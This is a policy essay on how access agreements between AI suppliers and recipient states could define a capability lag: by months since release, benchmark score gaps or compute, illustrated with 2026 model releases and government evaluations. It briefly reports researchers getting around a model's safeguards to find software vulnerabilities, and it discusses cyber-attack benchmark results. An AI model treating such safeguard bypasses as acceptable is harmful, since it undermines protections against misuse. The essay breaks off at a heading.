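# Defining the capability lag in frontier AI access agreements: months, benchmark gaps, training compute and effective compute

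## What a lag term does in an access agreement

In a frontier AI access agreement, a supplier, which may be a state or a company, lets a recipient state use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models that the recipient does not build itself. The recipient usually gives something up in return. The most it can give up is trying to develop frontier models, which are the most capable models in existence at a given date. The agreement can promise the recipient the best model that exists or one that stays some distance behind it. The lag term is the clause that sets this distance.

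The idea of offering access in exchange for restraint is a few years old. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested, as a speculative addition, that an international body could offer safe technology to countries that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, list conditional access among the reasons a leading state might share AI benefits. They add that sharing can ease a race by making a loss less harmful. But sharing also makes the recipient dependent on the leading state, which can later use that dependence as influence.

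Most states give up little by promising not to compete at the frontier, because they could not have kept up anyway. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, estimate that the cost of leading-edge models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and note that two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. Suppliers know that the promise is worth little, so recipients look for other things to trade. Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers against building frontier models. It suggests that they offer sites for data centres, investment and diplomatic support, and in return insist on the same commercial terms as US companies, which amounts to a lag of zero. Chatham House, the London policy institute, recommends exchanging specialised national capabilities for guaranteed long-term access.

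A lag term is meant to let the supplier sell its models widely and still keep a lead. *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (Chicago Policy Review, 2026) explains that, from Washington's side, rivals can copy or distil a frontier model that is on sale everywhere, while wide sales of models below the frontier spread American standards and fund the next generation. To serve both aims, the lag must be long enough to protect the lead and short enough that the recipient still wants the model.

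Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that even a permanent lag of two months could compound, because in fields such as cyber defence and financial trading a model has to match the adversary's, so no fixed level is good enough. This assumes that frontier models keep a distinct advantage over models a few months older, which Leicht grants is unsettled. The difference is plain over longer periods. Woodward and Rogoyski report a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times more steps of a simulated attack on a company network than the best model of eighteen months before. A recipient with an eighteen-month lag would have had the older model. A promise of access is worth nothing if the lag is longer than that of the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

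### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the US company Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order.

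Businesses and government users in allied countries had lost access "without warning and without any contractual remedy", as Woodward and Rogoyski put it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote to Anthropic that exports of the two models no longer needed a licence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. But the department can still withdraw access, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) points out.

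The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so in practice customers had to go back to less capable ones such as Opus 4.8. That is a lag with no stated size or end date. The dispute behind the order was also largely about how to measure the gap between models. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an exploit. The two sides had no agreed way to settle whether Fable 5 had done anything that models already on sale could not.

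Within days, G7 leaders were discussing a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced US models. A diplomatic source cited in The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* said that the partners could be countries or companies, and that the talks ran mainly through Lutnick, on the sidelines of the summit's opening dinner. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, says nothing conclusive came of the summit. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that European Union institutions had meanwhile openly demanded access to Mythos, and that only a few countries could run evaluations at first. Washington had even asked developers not to show new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, but it dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in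 The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

Political alignment is no substitute for a written promise. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that siding with a superpower does not guarantee access to its most advanced models in a crisis. Chicago Policy Review expects capability tiers, with different countries receiving different versions of the same systems, and forecasts that Japan, the United Kingdom, Australia and some European states will bargain for "better models, shorter delays, and clearer guarantees against abrupt revocation". The lag term sets the length of the delay, but protection against revocation needs its own clause, because a state entitled to a six-month-old model can still lose access to it suddenly.

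### What existing proposals define

No published agreement or proposal appears to both state a lag and define how to measure it. Some people suggest offering allies models that are one to three generations old, but do not define a generation. Work on benefit sharing discusses who should get access and why, but does not specify how far behind the frontier the shared models should be.

Draft treaties on AI development are more exact, but they set a ceiling rather than a lag. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would bar states from developing systems above a set limit of computing power, the Moratorium Threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues for a halt and would offer states access to supervised computing clusters and safe applications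 as an incentive to join. A body under the agreement could change the computing thresholds immediately if delay would endanger security, and the change would hold for 30 days unless a council objected. A lag term needs a similar revision procedure more urgently than a ceiling does, because the frontier moves whether or not the parties meet.

The other source a drafter can use is research on measuring AI progress, which already provides estimates of capability gaps. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by seven months on average since 2023. RUSI is more doubtful and calls the data on a lag of months "widely cited but proof-challenged". An average that is off by two months may still be good research, but in a contract with a six-month lag, that error is a third of the agreed period.

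### Five parts of a lag term

An invented clause might read, "Six months after a company in the supplier's jurisdiction releases a model that the agreed institute certifies as the most capable on the market, the supplier shall open that model to the recipient." This clause has five parts. The reference model, from which the lag runs, is the most capable one on the market. The unit is months, and the size is six. The institute does the measuring. The event that opens access is the end of the sixth month after release. The model the recipient then gets is the offered model.

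The reference model is hard to define. It could be the best model in the world, the best from the supplier's jurisdiction or the best from one named company. Safeguards complicate the definition further. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model released with different safeguards, so their usable capability differs. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, so a customer with formal access to the newest model gets a weaker one for those requests. Test results may not show this difference. In a British and American assessment that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, the testers ran the closed US models with system-level safeguards switched off, so the scores are for systems that ordinary customers do not receive. Suppliers may also hold stronger models that they have not released, and most measures cover only released models.

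Negotiators who agree on the size of a lag before choosing its unit have settled very little. Converting between six months, ten points on a test and a tenfold difference in computing power requires assumptions about how fast models improve.

Who measures is a political question as well as a technical one. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary preview of new models for the government. The threshold for which models it covers is classified, so a recipient who cannot read it cannot contest it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not published the testing framework it finished in August. RUSI contrasts this arrangement with the EU's AI Act, which gives the AI Office a published legal basis for demanding information and evaluating models. It also asks who sets access tiers, on what published criteria,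 and what recourse is open to those the tiers exclude.

The event that opens access may be a date, a test result, or the release of a newer model that moves the old one down a rank. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a US-led allied project, describes two forms this access could take. Users can reach the model directly through an API (an interface to a model that runs on the provider's computers), or the project can transfer the model to a licensed body in the recipient state, which then serves it locally. The choice matters because over an API the supplier can still throttle, alter or withdraw the model after the lag has run out.

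A lag term covers little by itself, as the June order shows. Fable 5 was three days old when the government acted. Under the hypothetical clause, a recipient would have had no right to the model until December, so the order would not have breached the agreement.

### Release, benchmarks, compute and algorithms

The month is the simplest unit for the lag because anyone can look up a model's release date, when the company made it available to customers. However, limited previews for chosen partners often come earlier. Months can also express a time gap, which is how long ago the frontier was at the offered model's current level.

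A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score models. The score gap is the difference between the reference model's score and the offered model's score on the same date. For example, ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests how well models can attack 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on it in July 2026, ahead of the previous best open-weight model at 24 per cent. In the most severe outcome, the attacker can run any code. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models averaged 20. The size of the gap therefore depends on which result the clause counts.

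Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. More compute has generally produced more capable models, so a clause can state the lag as a ratio of training compute. If the offered model was trained with a tenth of the reference model's compute, it is one generation behind, where a generation is a tenfold increase in compute.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that reduces the compute needed for a given capability. If better methods halve the requirement, a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP can match what used to take 2 × 10²⁵. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by a factor for the progress since a baseline date, which is two in this example. A fixed limit in raw FLOP allows more capability as methods improve, which is one reason MIRI wants adjustable thresholds.

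### Three tests for a definition

Both parties have a motive to game a lag term. A supplier that wants a longer lead can delay a launch or choose a benchmark that makes the offered model look better than it is. A recipient that wants a better model can test the offered one carelessly, with poor prompts and tools, and report a wider gap than there is.

A lag term based on a benchmark gap can stop limiting the lag once the benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Suppose a clause lets the offered model trail the reference model by at most ten points. If the reference model scores 60 per cent, the recipient must be offered a model that scores at least 50. Once the reference model scores 99, any model that scores at least 89 satisfies the clause, however old it is and however far it trails the newest model on work the benchmark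 doesn't cover.

A change in the pace of progress affects a lag set in months differently from one set in points. Suppose the frontier gains ten points a year on a scale with no maximum, so that a six-month lag equals a five-point lag. If the pace doubles, the six-month clause leaves the recipient ten points behind, while the five-point clause cuts the supplier's lead to three months. If progress stops, the recipient catches up within six months under the six-month clause, but may never get the last five points under the five-point clause.

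## Counting months since release

The simplest lag term gives the recipient each model a fixed number of months after its release. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026, so under a six-month lag the recipient would get it on 9 December. Neither side has to test anything, and no institute has to certify a result. Launch dates are public. For example, endoflife.date, a website that tracks how long software products stay in support, lists the launch date of each OpenAI model.

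A missed date is also easy to prove, so it is easier to penalise. In *Cut Off*, Leicht suggests that US allies offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. If a company broke that promise, the host state could cut the power to its data centre. It would struggle to justify doing so over a disputed test score, but could do so over a missed date.

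The parties still have to agree on what counts as a release. That became harder in 2026 because the leading companies began releasing their strongest models in stages.

### Which day starts the clock

The count of months could start when training ends, when someone outside the company first uses the model, when a limited preview opens, or at general availability, when any customer can buy it.

The end of training is the earliest of these dates and the hardest to observe. Anthropic saves snapshots of a model throughout training, according to its system card (the document that describes a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview. It made an early version widely available internally on 24 February 2026, but ran most of the published tests on the final snapshot. A lawyer could argue that either version is the finished model. Only the company knows these dates unless it publishes them, so a clause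 that counts from the end of training loses the main advantage of counting months.

The first outside user is often a tester. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups, including government organisations, to check for dangerous abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that the US government's voluntary preview can begin up to 30 days before a model's broader release. If the count began with a tester's first session, the supplier would have a reason to delay or skip outside testing. A clause that counts from first outside use should therefore exclude people who only evaluate the model.

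The two later events were far apart for Mythos Preview. Anthropic launched it on 7 April, according to AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview*, but only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity, and never made it generally available. Fable 5 was the first model of its class that ordinary customers could buy, as Nolan (2026) reported on 9 June in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*.

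OpenAI's GPT-5.6 took less time. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, on 26 June. All three became available to ChatGPT users on 9 July, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026).

| Event | Date in 2026 | Recipient's date with a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview opens for internal use | 24 February | 24 August 2026 |
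| Mythos Preview opens to partners | 7 April | 7 October 2026 |
| Fable 5 goes on general sale | 9 June | 9 December 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 opens to partners | 26 June | 26 December 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 becomes generally available | 9 July | 9 January 2027 |

For the Mythos class, the choice of starting event moves the recipient's date by 15 weeks, more than half of the agreed lag. For GPT-5.6, it moves the date by only 14 days, but OpenAI did not choose to stage the launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that the company had planned an open launch and switched to a limited preview at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the broad launch. If the agreed lag runs from general availability, a supplier state that can make such requests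 can decide when its own obligation begins.

Leicht expects staged access to become normal. A new model would go to US security agencies first, then to trusted defenders, then to vetted firms. Everyone else would get unrestricted access only once the next generation had started through the same stages. A six-month lag counted from general availability would then start when the model was already a generation old.

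The better starting point is the first day an outside organisation uses the model for its own work and not just to test it. That day was 7 April for Mythos Preview and 26 June for GPT-5.6. The clause should also require the supplier to notify the recipient within days, since the supplier may not announce a small preview. A supplier could object that it had good reason to restrict the preview, and that the recipient would be claiming a model nobody had judged fit for general sale. To meet this objection, the clause can give the recipient the model on the conditions that the preview's partners accepted, or let the supplier provide a safeguarded model of the same class instead. For Mythos Preview, such a model existed by June.

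### Delays, previews and new names

A company that delays a launch loses sales to all its customers, so it is unlikely to do so just to keep one recipient waiting. But it can use the model internally in the meantime. In a risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes heavy internal use for coding and data generation at a time when only certain customers had access. If the lag is counted in months since release, the count never starts for a model that the company keeps to itself.

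The remedy is a long-stop date, a deadline when the clock starts even if the company has not released the model. The deadline could fall 60 days after the model enters wide internal use. For Mythos Preview that would have been 25 April, still later than the partner release on 7 April. A long-stop date makes the calendar rule less simple, because the supplier has to report internal launches and someone has to be able to check the reports.

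Keeping a model in preview costs a supplier less than delaying it, because the supplier can sell the model without starting the count of months since release. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro as a preview on 18 November 2025, and it was still a preview on 9 March 2026, the date Google set for its shutdown. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user complained of less than two weeks' notice. Another customer asked in a second thread there what to move to. The stable 2.5 models had a retirement date in June 2026, and the newer models on offer were all previews. Google had no lag term to evade, but a recipient with a right to "generally available" models would never have received Gemini 3 Pro. The clause should treat a model as released once customers are using it, whatever its label.

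New version numbers cause a different problem. The earliest retirement dates that Anthropic lists for its current models mostly fall one year after launch, which puts the launch of Fable 5.1 at 1 September 2026 and that of Fable 5.2 at 9 November. Suppose a clause with a six-month lag refers only to "Fable". There are at least three ways to read it:

- If every version has its own clock, the recipient gets Fable 5 on 9 December 2026, 5.1 on 1 March 2027 and 5.2 on 9 May 2027.
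- If each update restarts the clock for the whole family, the recipient gets nothing as long as updates keep coming less than six months apart. The gaps so far were 12 weeks and 10 weeks.
- If the first launch counts for the whole family, the recipient gets Fable 5.2 on 9 December, one month after its release.

OpenAI's releases are even closer together. It launched GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks later, on 17 November. Only the first reading keeps the lag at six months, so the clause should state that the six months run separately for each version and do not restart when a later version is released. The clause can define a version by the separate identifier that OpenAI's API already gives each one.

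The opposite trick is to sell one model under two names, or to replace a model with a similarly capable one launched later. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, so if their launch dates ever differ, the earlier date should apply to both. Replacement is harder to deal with. Anthropic's launch announcement described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases. A recipient waiting for that level of capability would have expected it on 7 October. If Anthropic had withdrawn Mythos Preview before then and the lag had been counted from Mythos 5's launch, the recipient would have waited until 9 December.

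### Models that retire before the recipient's date

Companies retire old models to free computing capacity for new ones. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires publicly released models, and guarantees that its newest models will stay available for about a year. OpenAI gives six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons.

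The table compares the lives of several models with two possible lags.

| Model and channel | Launch | Closure | Months on offer | Months left after a six-month lag | Months left after a 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, preview | 18 November 2025 | 9 March 2026 | under 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1, ChatGPT | 12 November 2025 | 11 March 2026 | about 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, API | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
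| Claude Sonnet 4.5, API | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-5, API | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 | 10 | 4 |

With a 12-month lag, the recipient would have gained the right to Opus 4.1 on the day Anthropic switched it off. This can happen without bad faith, because these models last only about a year. An agreement with a lag of more than a few months therefore needs a separate promise about how long the model will stay available.

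How long a model stays available also depends on the platform, so the clause should name the one through which the recipient gets its access. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026 but kept it in the API, where its shutdown date is 1 April 2027. Anthropic's retirement dates apply only to platforms that it operates. Anthropic marked Mythos Preview as deprecated on 9 June 2026, two months after launch, and has not yet set a retirement date, while AWS promises to keep the model until at least 7 April 2027.

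The obvious remedy is a minimum period of service, for example 12 months from the day the recipient's access opens. Suppliers can do this. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term, and OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to customers who need a model after its shutdown. But keeping an old model running for one customer is expensive, and the supplier may refuse to commit or later try to get out of the commitment.

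A second remedy requires the supplier either to keep the old model available or to give the recipient the recommended replacement immediately. When Anthropic retired Opus 4.1, it recommended Opus 4.8, which was then about ten weeks old. Under a 12-month lag, the supplier would have had to keep Opus 4.1 running or provide Opus 4.8 more than nine months early. Most suppliers would keep the old model. The same requirement should apply when the supplier shuts a model down early for stated safety or compliance reasons, since otherwise that exception would leave the recipient with nothing.

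### The small-model loophole

Developers often sell several sizes of a model under one name, and the smaller ones are cheaper and less capable. If a clause entitles the recipient to "a model released six months ago", the supplier can satisfy it by offering the smallest size.

Models released close together can differ widely in capability. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 and GPT-5.4 Nano 12 days later. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.4 a score of 156.1 and Nano a score of 146.2 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks on one scale. That gap of almost ten points is larger than the gap of about eight points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart.

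If the supplier gives the recipient access to Nano on 17 September 2026, six months after its launch, the recipient gets roughly what any customer could buy 17 months earlier. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, scores 147.3, slightly more than Nano. The recipient could also get a better-scoring model without an agreement. The open-weight model Kimi K2.5, free to download since January, scores 148.2, and its successor, Kimi K2.6, scores 151.6.

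These scores have wide margins of error. Epoch's interval for Nano runs from 142.7 to 153.8, and the interval for o3 covers nearly the same range, so Nano may be the better model. The gap between Nano and GPT-5.4 is much more certain, since their intervals barely overlap.

Excluding models called "mini" or "nano" would have closed the loophole for GPT-5.4 but not for GPT-5.6, which uses the names Terra and Luna instead. *GPT 5.6 release* (ndurner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions, in which Terra roughly corresponds to the earlier mini tier and Luna to nano.

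An agreement is safer if it gives the recipient a right to every model the supplier offered six months earlier. The recipient can then pick the largest one, and nobody has to measure anything. If the supplier will give access to only one model per release, the clause can specify the one that scores highest in the supplier's own published results. This uses test scores again, but only to rank models that one company tested side by side.

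### What *Frontier Lag* found about age

In *Frontier Lag*, first posted in May 2026 and revised in September, Gringras and Salahshoor had to choose between months and capability to measure how outdated the models in academic research are. They searched a large catalogue of publications and found 18,574 papers that tested language models. For each paper whose model had an ECI score, they compared that score with that of the best public model at the time of the test. The median paper used a model 10.45 points behind, about the distance between GPT-5.4 and Nano. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

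Gringras and Salahshoor considered using age alone, meaning the number of months between a model's release and the test, but rejected it as their main measure because it cannot separate models of different tiers. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet on the same day, so they are always the same age, though Opus is clearly more capable. Gringras and Salahshoor still kept age as a check, and drew conclusions from an ECI gap only where the difference in age was in the same direction.

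They also measured the tier problem. In 4,014 papers, researchers had tested a model when a better one from the same family, released within 90 days of it, was available. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 points. This figure depends heavily on one pair, since researchers in 2,588 of the papers had tested GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was available. The study's data put those two releases exactly 90 days apart, but OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 is one day earlier. With that date, the pair falls outside the window and the median drops to 8.54 points. A lag term that treats releases within 90 days of each other as one generation would be just as sensitive to a one-day difference, so it should specify whose release dates count.

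Uncertain dates affected the main result as well. Fewer than a fifth of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full gave the date of their tests. For the rest, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. When they assumed no delay, the median gap rose to 14.84 points, and when they assumed a year, it fell to 3.83. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points. The models were behind the frontier in every version, but the size of the gap depended mainly on the test date.

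A supplier could also weaken a calendar rule by delivering the right model on the right day with its reasoning limited and its tools switched off. A model's performance depends on settings such as how long it may reason and whether it can use tools. In one of their illustrations, a programming benchmark score starts at 80.8 per cent, and about 10 per cent remains after nine downgrades. Much of this is estimated, and several of the downgrades also switch to an older model, so the example shows only that the effect can be large. The clause should entitle the recipient to the same settings and usage limits as the supplier's ordinary customers.

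### A calendar rule for "analog" models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose a calendar rule of this kind for AI safety research in *Position*. Any laboratory that releases a frontier model would have to publish a small open version of it, called an analog model, one to three months after deployment. They argue that researchers can develop safety methods on small models and transfer them to large ones. The delay would give the laboratory time to look for dangerous behaviour in the large model and check that the analog would not help anyone misuse it.

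The analog must have between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the frontier model's parameters, the numbers set during training. For a model with a trillion parameters, that means 5 to 50 billion. The range is wide so that outsiders cannot work out the size of the original, but it also lets a laboratory that wants to give away as little as possible choose the bottom of the range. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with eight billion parameters would cost about $93,000 to produce and host, roughly 0.1 per cent of the cost of training a frontier model. If a laboratory missed the deadline, regulators could fine it or suspend its future releases.

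An access agreement could borrow this proposal's definition of the model. The analog must have the same training data as the frontier model and a closely matching design, and the laboratory must then train it further on the frontier model's outputs. A laboratory therefore could not comply by publishing a new but unrelated weak model. The starting event needs a clearer definition, because "deployment" could mean the first limited preview or general availability. For Mythos Preview, the deadline would be 7 July 2026 at the latest under the first reading, but there would be no deadline under the second.

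The short delay is realistic only because the analog is weak. Upadhyay and colleagues designed it so that customers could not use it in place of the commercial product, which means the laboratory loses little by giving it away. A recipient state wants a model that can do the commercial product's work, so it will probably have to wait longer than three months.

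## Measuring the gap on named benchmarks

A clause that defines the lag in months refers only to dates, so it can leave the recipient with a small or weakened model. The parties can instead define the lag as a gap in benchmark scores, with a clause such as "The offered model shall score within ten points of the reference model on tests A, B and C."

The ten points mean little until the parties choose the tests, because a model can be level with the frontier on one benchmark and almost forty points behind on another.

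### DeepSeek V4 on nine tests

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) ran it on nine benchmarks alongside US models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the table, GPT-5.5 is the reference model and DeepSeek V4 Pro is the offered model.

| Benchmark | Type of task | GPT-5.5 (%) | DeepSeek V4 (%) | Gap in points |
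|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 32 | 39 |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another programming language | 78 | 44 | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract visual puzzles | 79 | 46 | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81 | 74 | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96 | 90 | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad-level and research-level science | 79 | 74 | 5 |
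| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 99 | 96 | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96 | 96 | 0 |

DeepSeek V4 meets a ten-point limit on six of the tests and misses it by more than twenty points on the other three. With the same model, the supplier would owe the recipient nothing better if the negotiators had named the mathematics tests, but would be far out of compliance if they had named PortBench. The three-point gap on OTIS-AIME amounts to about one question, since the test has 30 questions worth 3.3 points each.

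The clause should also state whether the ten points apply to every test or to an average, and how to calculate the average. DeepSeek V4's gap averages 14.4 points if every test counts equally. CAISI's overall score instead gives equal weight to five fields (cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics). If the clause did the same, the average gap would rise to 20 points, because the three mathematics tests would count for less. DeepSeek V4 would therefore meet a 15-point limit only if the clause weighted every test equally.

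DeepSeek V4 appears much closer to the frontier on the tests DeepSeek chose than on CAISI's. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, it is about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performs like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. The choice of tests could produce this difference without any misreporting, and CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek V4 did badly.

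Part of the difference may come from contamination. If a model has trained on a benchmark's tasks, either deliberately or because they were in web text, its score overstates what it can do on new tasks. CAISI describes PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set it used as held-out and uncontaminated, and DeepSeek V4 did badly on both. But CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, and the gap there was the largest. DeepSeek V4 may also be weaker at hacking, long software tasks and unfamiliar puzzles than at exam questions.

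CAISI found a similar pattern in GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. Z.ai placed the model's capability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly less capable than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 trailed Anthropic's Mythos Preview by 38 points on that benchmark, yet scored 97.8 per cent to Mythos Preview's 95.0 on SMT 2025. The SMT 2025 difference is within the margin of error, so the two models would count as equals under a clause that named only that benchmark.

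### Kimi K3 and the choice within one field

Naming a field instead of a test does not settle how large the gap is, because tests of the same field can also disagree. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench. The leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, so the gap was 44 points. The gap would be 49 points if the clause counted only attacks that let intruders run code of their choice.

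The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best US models reached step 28.5, a gap of 36 per cent of the 32 steps. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable US models did so in six and seven, a gap of 50 to 60 percentage points. If a clause allowed a gap of 40 points "in cyber capability", whether Kimi K3 met it would depend on which of these results the evaluator used.

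General rankings from the same summer showed a much smaller gap. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between Chinese and US models at a record low of 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May. Kimi K3, released a month later, impressed the same analysts.

The Decoder suggests why a model could do well in general but badly at cyber attacks. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for cyber attacks, so a model trained on those outputs would learn little about such attacks. The accusation is unproven, but a supplier could create the same pattern by training a small model on selected outputs of its best one and offering the small model. The recipient therefore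 needs tests in every field where it plans to use the model.

### When the scores approach 100 per cent

Benchmarks now saturate so quickly that a test can become useless within the first year of an agreement. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score at launch in July 2025 was about 5 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 problems, or 13 per cent, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

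ARC-AGI-3 lasted an even shorter time. It is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released it in late March 2026. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both scored below 1 per cent. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that by November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The first test in the series stayed useful from 2019 to 2024, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A forum thread headed intenex quotes the designer of ARC-AGI-3 as having expected saturation in about a year, twice as long as it took GPT-6 Astra.

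When scores are near the top of the scale, almost any recent model can satisfy a clause that allows a ten-point gap. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI reports 95.0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, 92.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.4 for Opus 5, 90.0 for Fable 5.1 and 89.2 for Fable 5. If Astra were the reference model, the supplier could offer any of the other four.

The gaps between these models are wider on harder tests. GPT-5.6 Sol is 2.5 points behind Astra on ARC-AGI-2 but 55 points behind on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup (7.8 per cent against 62.7 per cent). Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is 0.7 points behind Astra on GPQA-Diamond but 39 points behind on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark.

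A very hard test has the same defect. In spring 2026, the best models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, so a model that failed every game was within ten points of the frontier. A ten-point clause constrains the supplier only after the reference model passes 10 per cent and until the offered model reaches 90 per cent.

A supplier that wants to protect its lead may ask for the opposite clause, requiring the offered model to be at least ten points behind. On a saturated test, where newer models score above 90 out of 100, none of them could be ten points behind, so the supplier would never have to offer them.

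The parties could compare failure rates instead of scores. A model that scores 90 per cent fails ten times as often as one that scores 99. If the offered model could fail at most twice as often as the reference model, the limit on ARC-AGI-2 would be 10 per cent, because Astra fails 5 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 7.5 per cent, would qualify, and Fable 5, at 10.8 per cent, would not. But the result would then depend on very few questions. On a 30-question test, a model that gets a second question wrong doubles its failure rate, and that question may itself be faulty.

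The more robust solution is to replace a test before it saturates, for example when the reference model passes 80 per cent. But switching tests can abruptly change the measured gap. If the parties had replaced ARC-AGI-2 with ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, the gap for a supplier offering GPT-5.6 Sol would have grown from 2.5 points to 55 with the same two models. The clause needs a transition period and rules for choosing the new test that neither side can manipulate once it knows the scores.

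### Incentives to distort the scores

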